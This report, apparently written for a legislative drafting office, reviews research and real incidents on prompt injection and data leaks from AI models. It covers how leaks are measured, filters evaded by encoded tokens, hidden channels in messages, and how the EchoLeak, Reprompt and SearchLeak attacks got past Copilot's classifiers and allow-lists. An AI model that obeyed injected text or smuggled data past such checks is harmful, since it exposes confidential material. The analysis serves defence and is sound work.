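An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 4.5 rose steeply with repeated attempts by an automated attacker, built by Gray Swan, that adapted to the model. Because these rates apply to coding work and an older model, they are better evidence of the effect of persistence than of the risk to a legislature today.

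Repeating an attack doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. When Aljumaily and colleagues tested their strictest monitor on the larger model, attacks succeeded every time on one of the 13 tasks and never on the others, a rate of 7.7% (1/13). Repeating the attacks ten times would leave the rate at 7.7%. If attacks instead had a 7.7% chance of succeeding at each attempt on every task, ten independent attempts on a task would succeed at least once about 55% of the time (1 − 0.923¹⁰). The average alone doesn't show the office whether it has one task to fix or a risk that grows with each attempt.

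Studies also disagree about how reliably an attack must work to count as successful. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, shows that the measured success rate can fall sharply when a test requires the same text to succeed repeatedly. For example, an injection that works 80% of the time would pass a test requiring ten successes in ten independent runs only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). For a confidential bill, the stricter test understates the danger because one success is enough to expose the text.

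The usual measure also doesn't account for the attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that it counts a jailbreak that works on the first query the same as one that uses every allowed query, and proposes giving less weight to successes that need more steps. This makes sense when each step risks discovery, but it would understate the threat from the lobbying firm, which can make its failed attempts in private.

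Errors in scoring can distort the rate as well, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows. Suppose attacks truly succeed in a share α of cases, and a judge correctly recognises a share T of the successes but wrongly reports success in a share F of the failures. The reported rate is then

αT + (1 − α)F

If α is 2%, T is 90% and F is 5%, the reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The error grows with repeated attempts. Even if a defence never fails, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors would report at least one success in 39% of series of 100 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

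AgentDojo reduces this problem by having a program check whether the attacker's action took place. Such checks are harder when the harm is in what the assistant writes. Aljumaily and colleagues counted a report as falsified only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so their program missed falsehoods that were worded differently. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 attacks by hand and agreed on 96% of them. They disagreed mainly about whether paraphrased or malformed attempts should count.

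Rates from different papers cannot safely be compared. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that injection studies use different assistants, attacks and definitions of success, and concludes that the studies show a partial reduction in risk. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, cites recent work that treats "attack success rate" as a single name for several different measures.

The same work, according to Han, found that in most failed attacks the model ignores the injection rather than refusing it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants' stored notes, defines a refusal as explicitly rejecting the request or recognising the text as untrusted, and ignoring as answering the user's ordinary request without taking up the attacker's. Both count as a failed attack, but only a refusal can warn the clerk that a submission is hostile. The model may also have ignored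 an injection only because the attacker chose the wrong wording, in which case the next version could work.

Han therefore divides the results into four groups: the model refuses, the attack is only partly carried out, the surrounding software blocks it, or it succeeds. In Han's experiments, a strong label that marked incoming messages as untrusted raised the share of attacks the model refused by 56 to 61 percentage points. The label also disrupted legitimate work. When Han asked one agent program to register a harmless calculator tool, the label cut successes from 19 in 20 attempts to three with one model, mostly because the program blocked the step, and from 20 to none with another, because the model refused every time.

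## Experiments on output checks

Two studies from 2026 tested exact matching, which blocks an output if it contains a known secret. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks past such a filter in thousands of attacks, while in the other study exact matching barely reduced leaks. The results are compatible because the two studies defined leaks differently.

### A filter with no recorded leaks

Deep and colleagues used one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro to attack another, with the model's built-in safety filters switched off. The defending copy had three made-up credentials in its standing instructions, and the attacking program tried to extract them through ordinary chat messages. This is direct prompt injection, so it is closer to a staff member prying into another member's draft than to the lobbying firm's email. In each round, the program sent ten messages, scored the replies and wrote ten more, partly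 by varying the messages that had scored best.

A reply scored 0.30 for each credential it contained, 0.10 for the bot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions. Any score above zero counted as a leak, and 0.9 or more as a critical leak.

The researchers tested nine configurations. The table leaves out the one with no defence, which failed almost at once, and the one that combined every defence except the output filter.

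| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening (patterns and a second model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters | 84 |
| Order of authority stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules repeated at the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences combined | None in 500 |

The defences that failed scored near zero for many rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, the defence that repeated the security rules had a leak rate of 0.4% and a worst score of 0.05, which would have looked good in a short test. By round 277, its leak rate was 3.8% and its worst score was 0.95.

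Deep and colleagues then ran the output filter three times by itself and three times with the other defences, with 5,000 attacks in each run. They recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but that is the total for each configuration, and the six runs make 30,000. Elsewhere the paper claims complete disclosure "across all nine configurations tested", which its own results contradict. The miscount hardly affects the statistics. With no leaks in 15,000 independent attempts, the true rate would probably be below 0.02%, and with none in 30,000, below 0.01%.

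The larger problem is that the filter and the scorer both look for strings from the same standing instructions. The filter is therefore designed to block almost any reply that would score above zero. Deep and colleagues concede that a reworded or encoded credential would pass the filter and score zero, so the study would record the leak as a successful defence.

The attacking program also used this score to decide which attacks to develop. A message that produced an encoded credential would have scored zero, giving the program no basis for keeping it. The score therefore did little to steer the search towards the filter's main weakness. It also did not count anything the attacker could infer from the model's refusals.

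In the experiment, persuading the model had no effect on the filter, which was ordinary code. The filter kept blocking verbatim secrets under sustained attack, whereas each of the other defences failed when used alone. But an outsider can decode an encoded password and use it, so even passwords, the simplest kind of secret, need more protection than a filter that blocks verbatim text.

With the filter removed from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak (0.46%), and the worst score was 0.10. A complete credential in plain form would have scored 0.30, so no reply contained one. Each of the remaining defences had allowed a critical leak when used alone, so layering them evidently limited the damage. However, this was a single run on one model, and the scorer would have missed an encoded credential.

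Deep and colleagues tested three models with only their built-in safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three credentials within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could reflect a weaker attacker, a stronger defender, or both. The researchers didn't test the output filter on GPT-5.4 or Claude.

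The study also included no ordinary requests, so it gives no false positive rate. No reply that passed the filter contained even the bot's name, which is not confidential. In a drafting office, a filter that strict might block every email that mentions the tax bill's title.

### A scorer that recognises altered secrets

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested exact matching under harder conditions. Their assistant held an artificial access token, which it was allowed to send to only one trusted site. The user asked for a summary of a web page written by the attacker, and the assistant took one step, either a tool call or a reply. An attack succeeded if the hostile page made the assistant leak the token and a harmless version of the page did not.

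With no output check, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with ten kinds of plainly worded injection. The researchers then tried eight versions of the last kind, seven of which presented the leak as a routine part of the task. These succeeded in 40% of trials overall, but success depended heavily on wording, and two versions worked every time. For one approach, an attacker who tried three of the researchers' wordings would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked.

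The output check blocked any request that contained the token and was addressed to an untrusted site. It stopped every leak of the unaltered token, but Rahman and Kim point out that this follows from their definition of a leak. So they wrote injections that made the model alter the token before sending it, and used a scorer that could reverse every alteration. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o trials that leaked the token, with 20 trials for each form.

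| Form of the token | No check | Exact matching | Normalising, then matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Five anticipated alterations, on average | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| All six forms above | 56.7 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Three unanticipated alterations, on average | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The fall from 56.7% to 50.0% came entirely from the unaltered token. For each of the five alterations, the leak rate was the same with the check as without it. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that exact matching stops unaltered secrets but not altered ones. Deep and colleagues couldn't have seen the failure on altered secrets because their scorer missed them too.

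Normalising the text before checking it eliminated leaks in the forms that the software could reverse, but gave no protection against three other alterations. The 33.3% success rate for those three is an average of one that succeeded in every trial and two that never did, so it would change with a different selection. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly to produce one of the two unsuccessful forms, it got the answer wrong every time. A more capable model might produce it correctly, which would give attackers another way past the check.

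Normalising also can't help against "Farmers will pay more for diesel from April", which reveals the tax bill without any encoding.

Two defences that don't check the output also did well in the same laboratory. A second model, instructed to look for attempts to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 hostile pages and no harmless ones. Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because the detector's prompt described the attacks it would see. A rule forbidding the assistant to reveal the token "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to none in 120 trials. When the researchers removed that phrase and kept only the list of forbidden behaviours, leaks rose to 48.8%. An office could add such a rule at no cost, but its effect evidently depends on the exact wording.

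### Checks that ignore the content

Rahman and Kim also compared five set-ups on an assistant that ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the token leaked.

| Defence | Token in any form | Unanticipated alterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Separate channel for the web page | 38.8 | 6.7 |
| SecAlign | 32.5 | 16.7 |
| Destination allow-list | 0.0 | 0.0 |
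| Separate planner and reader | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SecAlign was working as its developers intended. It resisted all 20 trials of a standard injection that the undefended model always obeyed. Its training didn't carry over to a tool-using assistant facing an injection that looked like part of its task.

The zeros in the last two rows are largely a result of the designs. The allow-list refused every untrusted site, and the model that read the page never had the token. The paper is inconsistent about whether the planner made any mistakes. It reports no leaks in 100 trials with plainly worded injections, but then refers to one mistake in 100.

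These tests provide little evidence of how much the defences disrupt ordinary use. The researchers didn't measure how much legitimate traffic the allow-list would block. The split design produced a usable summary in nine of ten trials, but the task didn't require the planner to have access to the page's contents. Shukla and colleagues found much more disruption when they tested a modified version of FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system. It completed none of the ordinary tasks in an email-answering application and 38.5% of those in a human resources assistant. They were comparing it with their own method, so another team might have adapted it more successfully.

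Rahman and Kim decline to rank the first three defences in their table because they say the 17.6-point spread in leak rates is within the roughly 13-point swing they saw between two runs of the same test. But 17.6 is larger than 13, and they also misstate the swing. The two runs had 51 and 64 successes out of 160, a difference of 13 trials but only 8.1 percentage points. Those runs also used GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to random variation in Llama.

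If each set-up had 80 trials, as the split design did, there were 17 leaks with no defence and 31 with the separate channel. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. But the researchers repeated the same few wordings, so the trials weren't independent and the ranking is still uncertain. Whatever the ranking, none of the three came close to stopping the leaks, which is the more important finding.

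Alpay and Alpay also recorded no leaks when they controlled what the model could read. One of their tests resembles a legislature that holds drafts from several members. The software retrieved documents from two clients, but the user was entitled to see only one client's documents, and the other client's contained a marked secret. With no defence, the models revealed the marker in three of 16 runs. Putting delimiters around the untrusted text raised this to nine of 16. When the software removed the other client's text before it reached the model, there were no leaks.

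They also combined this access check with a pattern filter, restrictions on tool names, redaction and delimiters. The combination had no violations in 48 attacks across three tests, but 16 of those attacks came from a test in which the models resisted every attack even without a defence. In all 48 cases the software removed the target marker from the model's input, so the model could have output the marker only by inventing it.

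None of these layers checked the output. Alpay and Alpay's formula for the benefit of an output check includes the check's miss rate, r, which they didn't measure. They used very small models (0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters) and acknowledge that their scorer misses paraphrases. The result supports withholding documents from an assistant whose user isn't entitled to them. It offers less help to staff working on the tax bill, because their assistant has to read it.

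### A test of ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim also tried some of their injections on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret. None of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret. The same kinds of page had succeeded up to 100% of the time against GPT-4o when they called it through OpenAI's programming interface, so something in the product evidently made the injections less effective.

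The researchers could not determine whether the product used a different model or stricter standing instructions, cleaned the web pages, or screened them for injections. They tested only leaks in replies, which may be easier to filter than other leaks. The assistant also had no connected email account or file store, and these features create most of the risk in the drafting office.

The 95% confidence interval for the leak rate runs from zero to 7.4%. At a rate of 7.4%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 54% of the time (1 − 0.926¹⁰). The data are not evidence that the rate is this high, but 48 trials are too few to rule it out. The interval applies only to pages like those tested, and an attacker who adapted the pages to the product might succeed more often.

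The laboratory results have other limits. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the five other models were smaller. The assistant took only one step, so it couldn't retry after a refusal or split the secret across several messages. The token also had no legitimate use in the task, so the researchers could treat every appearance as a leak. The drafting office can't do the same with the tax bill, which regularly appears in legitimate outputs.

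### Hidden data in permitted messages

Messages to approved recipients can carry hidden data. These recipients may include the lobbying firm if the drafting office answers letters from the public. An acknowledgement that seems to contain nothing confidential could encode part of the tax bill in its spacing or choice of words, and neither exact matching nor a list of approved addresses would stop it.

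Metere tested a series of checks designed to remove such hidden channels. For each channel, one program hid random bits in a message, and another tried to recover them after the checks had altered the text. The remaining capacity of the channel is the mutual information between a hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers all four combinations of hidden and recovered bits. The result is 1 if the receiver always recovers the bit and 0 if the recovered bit is unrelated to the hidden one. A receiver that is right 75% of the time, whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1, gets about 0.19 bits of information per hidden bit. This is a better measure than counting the secrets a filter recognises, because it depends on what the receiver can recover.

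Under the default settings, the checks closed the channels that used invisible characters, lookalike letters and the order of data fields. Four others, which used spacing, punctuation, choice of synonyms and blocks of encoded text, kept their full capacity because the software flagged every message that used them but let the data through. When Metere switched on full enforcement, the capacity of every tested text channel fell to zero.

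Messages can also carry information in their timing. Rounding the sending times reduced this channel's capacity to about a fifth, and sending at fixed intervals removed the channel. Metere notes that one bit can always escape through the assistant's choice of whether to send a message.

Metere's company makes the software, and Metere wrote both the checks and the programs that hid the data. The zeros therefore resemble Rahman and Kim's results for alterations that their normaliser anticipated. Each text channel had only 20 trials. The perfect flagging rate is also hard to interpret because every message in the test contained hidden data, so software that flagged every message would have scored just as well.

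Metere says the default settings guarantee no false positives but reports no test on ordinary correspondence. Full enforcement would be especially problematic for legislative text, because it replaces synonyms and changes passive sentences to active ones. These changes might be acceptable in a covering email, but changing a word in a draft bill can change its legal effect.

### Secrets without a fixed wording

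In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers use artificial strings as secrets because it can be hard to decide whether a reply discloses sensitive information. Sensitivity depends on context, and models often paraphrase what they read. Evertz and colleagues therefore count a leak only if the exact secret appears in a message that the attacker can see.

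One demonstration by Evertz and colleagues closely matches the drafting office's situation. The user asked an assistant with access to email and a file store to summarise a message. The message told the assistant to find a file and email the attacker the four-digit password inside. Two versions of Llama 3.1 did this instead of summarising the message in 99% of 200 attempts. Evertz and colleagues describe their measure as a conservative lower bound, since a system that can't protect a fixed string probably can't protect more complex information. But a system that never reveals the password might still tell an outsider what the tax bill does.

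None of these six papers reports a test where the secret is a document's meaning, and none measures how often an output check wrongly blocks real office text. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* shows that exact matching can miss useful disclosures, but not how often a check designed for meaning would miss a leak.

The closest evidence for office work comes from Shukla and colleagues, who rewrote the code of applications for human resources, email and hiring. Attackers had been able to make the human resources assistant reveal one employee's bonus records to another, much as an assistant might show one member's draft to another member's staff. After the changes, none of the attacks on the three applications succeeded. The email application still completed all its ordinary tasks and the hiring application completed 97.1%, but the human resources assistant completed only 76.9%. These rates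 measure task completion on model-generated requests, so they don't show how often an output check would stop a real message.

Shukla and colleagues report a 91% reduction in leakage for another application, which monitors a telephone network. They calculated this from the sum of the success rates for four kinds of attack, which was 81.9% before the changes and 7.4% afterwards. These sums aren't success rates, but if each kind of attack had the same number of attempts, the average success rate fell from 20.5% to 1.9%, which is still a reduction of about 91%.

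A legislature could measure false alarms on its own past correspondence, provided the reviewers were entitled to read it. If a check raises no false alarms on n independent harmless messages, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. With 300 messages, the bound is about 1%, which would still allow about 100 false alarms a day in a legislature whose assistants produce 10,000 outputs a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages with no false alarms.

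## Failures and fixes in deployed assistants

In most of these experiments, researchers tested defences in software they had built for the purpose. A drafting office would more likely buy an assistant that already combines several defences. Much of the public evidence on how well such combinations work comes from flaws that security researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistants and reported privately, so that Microsoft could fix them before the details became public.

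### A layered defence as its provider describes it

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) sets out the defences of Gemini, the assistant built into Gmail and Google Docs:

1. Google trains the model on examples of attacks, which makes it more likely to ignore injected instructions.
2. Classifiers screen emails and files for malicious instructions. If they flag everything, Gemini gives no answer. If they flag only some of the material, Gemini answers from the rest.
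3. Reminders around the retrieved text tell the model to keep to the user's task.
4. A sanitiser stops external images from loading and removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service helps to identify as unsafe.
5. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
6. When a defence stops an attack, Gemini tells the user and links to an explanation.

The first three layers depend on how a model interprets the lobbying firm's submission, so one well-worded text might get past all of them. The ban on external images works however persuasive the text is. The link filter is weaker because it has to recognise a site as unsafe, and the firm could use its own respectable website. The notice comes too late to stop anything, but it alerts the clerk to a hostile submission.

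Google gives no success rate for its combined layers of defence. It claims only that they make attacks harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot. Google also reports that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that is weak evidence of how well the layers stop prompt injections.

Microsoft (2025) uses similar layers and divides them into probabilistic defences, such as spotlighting and classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft says it tries to ensure that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every one. It limits the data Copilot can use, blocks known ways of sending data out, and leaves some final steps to the user, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted in Outlook.

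Microsoft also explains that after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, it blocked that route and looked for variants. Two months before it published this account, Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, another leak through an image.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found a vulnerability called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, and reported it in January 2025. The attack began with an email from outside the organisation. If the recipient later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the injected text could make Copilot put confidential material from the recipient's other emails, files or chat history into the address of an image in its reply. The image loaded automatically, which sent the material to the attacker without the recipient clicking anything.

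Copilot's first safeguard against this was a classifier that screened incoming text for injections. It could work only if injections looked different from ordinary mail, but the researchers' email read like a message to a colleague. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, adds that training a good classifier requires a large collection of realistic injections, which hardly exists.

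Copilot also removed external links and images from its replies, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.

The last barrier was the browser's content security policy, a list of the only sites from which a page may load images. This is a destination allow-list, so it should have held even after the model obeyed the attacker. But Microsoft had included its own services on the list, in effect treating them as unable to forward data, and one of them would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted only that approved service, which then passed the data on.

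Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the recipient. The injection could also suppress these citations, because the model selected which sources to cite.

These safeguards each failed for a different reason. The classifier mislabelled text, the link filter was incomplete, and the allow-list had a bad entry. Even so, multiplying their miss rates would have understated the risk. That calculation estimates how often a typical attack gets past every layer, but the researchers looked for a way past each layer in turn and combined what they found. They could then reuse the combination until Microsoft changed the software.

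Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it published an advisory on 11 June. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before then. Rules that kept labelled files away from Copilot would presumably have limited what an attacker could take, but customers had to wait about four months after the report for Microsoft to fix the vulnerability.

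Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside text, and that customers can keep outside communications out of Copilot in some contexts. Stripping links closes one route, but excluding outside mail does more because it removes one of the three conditions for a leak. Microsoft confirmed in a July 2026 notice that data loss prevention rules can stop Copilot from processing external email content. The drafting office couldn't apply such a rule to an assistant that summarises public submissions, but it could apply one to a separate assistant that searches the bill store.

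Reddy and Gujral also chart which defences would have stopped each step of EchoLeak. Strict content policies, which limit where the browser may send requests, do well, as does human approval, while scanning outgoing text for personal data does badly. They describe the chart's ticks as test results, but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments and worked only from public accounts, so the chart is reasoned opinion. Its support for strict content policies also needs qualifying, because Copilot had such a policy and the problem was which destinations Microsoft had allowed.

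### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Attackers could exploit the next two flaws through a link. Many assistants let a web address contain a question, so clicking the link opens the assistant with the question already entered. Copilot Personal, the consumer version, also ran the question automatically. An attacker who persuaded someone to click could therefore make Copilot follow the attacker's instructions as though the user had typed them.

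*Reprompt* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, explains why Copilot's protection against data leaks failed. Copilot removed sensitive data only from the first web request in a series, a choice Varonis suspects Microsoft made for speed. The attacker's server could also send further instructions during the session, so checking the original link wouldn't have revealed what the attacker was trying to obtain. Varonis told Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched the flaw by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). Microsoft 365 Copilot wasn't affected.

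This attack is a problem even for designs that enforce a policy outside the model, because they treat the user's request as genuine. If the clerk clicked such a link, a planner like CaMeL's would turn the attacker's text into the plan and treat any outside address in it as the clerk's own choice. Only the rule on permitted readers would still stop the tax bill from being sent outside. Comparison methods such as AttriGuard would attribute the search to the clerk. Varonis recommends that vendors treat text from links as untrusted from start to finish. In the drafting office, that would mean at least requiring the clerk to read and approve the text before it runs.

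In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) reports that the Varonis team found the same kind of link worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search, which covers an organisation's email, calendars and files. The attack then had to get past two more safeguards. Microsoft's software made images in a reply harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so an image could load first. The content security policy limited images to approved sites, but these included Bing, which had a feature that fetched outside addresses on request. Microsoft had repeated the allow-list mistake from EchoLeak with a different service, a year after fixing the original.

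Taler's demonstration extracted the subject line of an email. Taler says an attacker could also have reached message contents, meeting details and files, since Copilot has all of the user's permissions. For the drafting office, leaking even a subject line would be harmful if it named the "Farm Fuel Relief (Repeal) Bill".

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, published on 4 June 2026, rates SearchLeak as critical but gives it a severity score of only 6.5 out of 10, a mismatch The Next Web also noticed. The scoring formula gives equal weight to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. SearchLeak affected only secrecy, and the victim had to click a link, which lowers the score further. A legislature protecting unintroduced bills cares mostly about secrecy, so an office that ranked flaws by this score would rank SearchLeak too low.

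Microsoft's advisory states that the company has fully fixed the flaw and that customers need do nothing. It explains little about what went wrong, so customers have to rely on the people who discovered the flaw to learn which safeguard failed. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists EchoLeak under the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, with an almost identical one-sentence description. Another Microsoft advisory from 2026 also has that title.

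Varonis may have found another flaw of this kind, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). It again used a link and affected both the personal and business versions of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in August 2026. If the summary is right, Microsoft fixed three link-based flaws in about eight months. Each patch evidently closed one hole but left Copilot running text from links somewhere else.

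### Labels that stopped working

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some confidential emails even though organisations had labelled them and set data loss prevention rules to keep Copilot from using them. No attacker was involved. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* dates the discovery to 21 January and the start of the fix to early February. Microsoft confirmed the fault and attributed it to an error in its code.

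The fault affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders, but the inbox seems to have stayed protected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. In a drafting office lawyer's mailbox, those folders would hold unfinished advice and advice already sent to members.

Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, DIGIT reports. The health service in England, whose support site carried a notice of the problem, told the BBC that the fault hadn't exposed patient information, according to GMX. Neither statement addresses the main concern, which is prompt injection. The lawyer was entitled to read their own email, but the label was meant to keep its text out of the assistant's input, where an injection could reach it. During those weeks, an attacker with a flaw like EchoLeak could have stolen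 more.

Here one coding error made both the labels and the rules built on them ineffective, without anyone having to trick the model. Keeping a text away from the model is still safer than checking the reply, but it depends on ordinary code applying the rule in every folder. An office could watch for such faults itself by putting a harmless labelled email containing a made-up fact in each folder and asking Copilot about that fact every day. A correct answer would mean that the exclusion had failed.

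### Whether developers expect a complete solution

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) covers Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. It concludes that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in Fortune (2025). Two weeks earlier, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that developers might never properly mitigate prompt injection and had urged them to limit the harm a compromised model can do, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

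OpenAI and Microsoft have an interest in saying this because it lowers customers' expectations. The National Cyber Security Centre, which sells no assistant, reached much the same view. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The ranking shows how seriously security specialists take the problem, not whether it can be solved.

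These statements are about stopping models from ever obeying an injection. An office can still guarantee against a particular leak, for example by running an assistant with no access to the bill store.

Despite its pessimism, OpenAI tries to find and fix weaknesses in its Atlas browser quickly. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train an automated attacker, then patches the weaknesses the attacker finds. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI's expectation that this cycle will "materially reduce real-world risk over time". This is OpenAI's forecast about its own product, but the idea that imperfect layers of defence prevent many incidents has some support.

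Taler points out that every link in the SearchLeak attack on Copilot was necessary, so the data would have stayed inside if any one of the three safeguards had held. To exploit Copilot, Ravia's team had to check the approved sites one by one until it found a service that would pass data on without the recipient's help, so someone who only copied an injection from the internet would have failed. Rahman and Kim's small test of ChatGPT found no leaks, which also suggests that commercial safeguards stop some attacks that work on a model without them.

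A little evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind website buttons that offer an AI summary. The prompts were meant to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. In several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported, which suggests that its fixes had worked against those attempts. The finding also makes the lobbying firm a more believable attacker, because these were ordinary businesses in 14 industries looking for a commercial advantage. A similar prompt aimed at a legislature could slant a briefing without leaking any data.

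### What disclosures leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak, because each disclosure shows that a vulnerability existed but not how many attacks the same safeguards had stopped. Ten disclosures in a year could mean that a product is badly built or that many capable people are examining it.

For the same reason, the run of Copilot flaws doesn't show that Gemini is safer. Google says EchoLeak's automatic image leak doesn't apply to Gemini because Gemini doesn't load external images. That is a good reason to expect this leak to fail, but data could still leak by other routes. Before EchoLeak, Willison (2025) had seen the same basic pattern in about a dozen products, with an injection putting private data into a link.

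The researchers who found these flaws also chose what to look for and how to describe it. Aim Security and Varonis both sell security products, and Ravia's account recommends Aim's own safeguard as the remedy. The companies' technical findings are still credible, since Microsoft accepted and fixed the flaws, but their broader claims about what criminals could have done deserve more caution.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak or SearchLeak against a real victim. Microsoft's advisory lists SearchLeak as not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak, but it did so three days after the flaw became public, which left little time for evidence to emerge.

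How much comfort this offers depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose that, before looking for evidence, the office puts the chance that somebody exploited a flaw at q, and that exploitation would have come to light with probability d. If nothing comes to light, and there are no false reports, the chance that somebody exploited it is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 10% and d is 90%, the silence lowers the chance to about 1%. If d is 20%, the chance is still about 8%, so the office has learned very little from the silence.

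For EchoLeak, d was probably low for the customer. Reddy and Gujral explain that the recipient would have seen at most something like a broken image, and the browser had contacted only a Microsoft address. Microsoft was better placed to notice because the data passed through its servers, but how much better depends on what it logged and how long it kept the logs. A leaked bill would be even harder to trace. If a lobbying firm learned about the tax bill this way and quietly prepared its clients, the legislature might never discover that anyone outside had read it.

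## What legislatures have published about their own use

A drafting office that looks to other legislatures for advice will find few technical details. Most public evidence consists of memos to staff, journalists' accounts of internal rules, and general guidelines. The rules mainly cover which tools staff may use, what material they may enter into them, and who must check the results.

### The US Congress

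In March 2026, the chief information officer of the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's computers, approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with Senate data. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the memo. Suggested uses for Copilot include drafting documents, summarising information and preparing briefing material.

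The memo relies on approved tools and secure hosting. Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's government cloud, and whatever staff share with it stays there under the same controls as other Senate data. According to the memo, Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless someone includes it in a prompt, and doesn't search drives, email or shared folders by itself. This limit matters more against prompt injection than the choice of cloud, because an attack like EchoLeak works only if the assistant retrieves the hostile email. But a staff member could create the same danger by pasting a lobbyist's letter and an unintroduced bill into one conversation.

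The limit presumably depends on how the Senate has set up the product, since Copilot Chat could read mail in the organisations affected by the labelling fault of early 2026. The memo describes the limit only for Copilot, not for Gemini or ChatGPT.

The approvals follow an October 2025 framework with one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, described the framework to FedScoop for *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The three assistants are the first in the official-data tier. In 2023, the Senate allowed ChatGPT and two other chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. The Senate has published neither the framework nor its AI policy, and the Sergeant at Arms didn't answer FedScoop's questions about how it approves tools,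 so outsiders can't tell whether approval includes testing for prompt injection.

The House permits the same three assistants and Anthropic's Claude. AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* reports that the Senate had not approved Claude. *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, draws on POPVOX's review to summarise the House policy of September 2024. Staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. They need a manager's approval to use it for constituents' letters or a member's talking points, and they may not use constituents' personal information when they do casework with AI.

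The House appears to have relaxed its rules on draft bills. *Unleashing Efficiency*, by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, quotes early guidance that told offices not to share any draft legislation with AI tools. By 2026 a Republican aide was using Copilot to write appropriations amendments, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Current House guidance forbids staff to enter sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into a chatbot or to let one finalise legislation. The Post doesn't report whether an unintroduced bill counts as sensitive, which a drafting office would most need to know.

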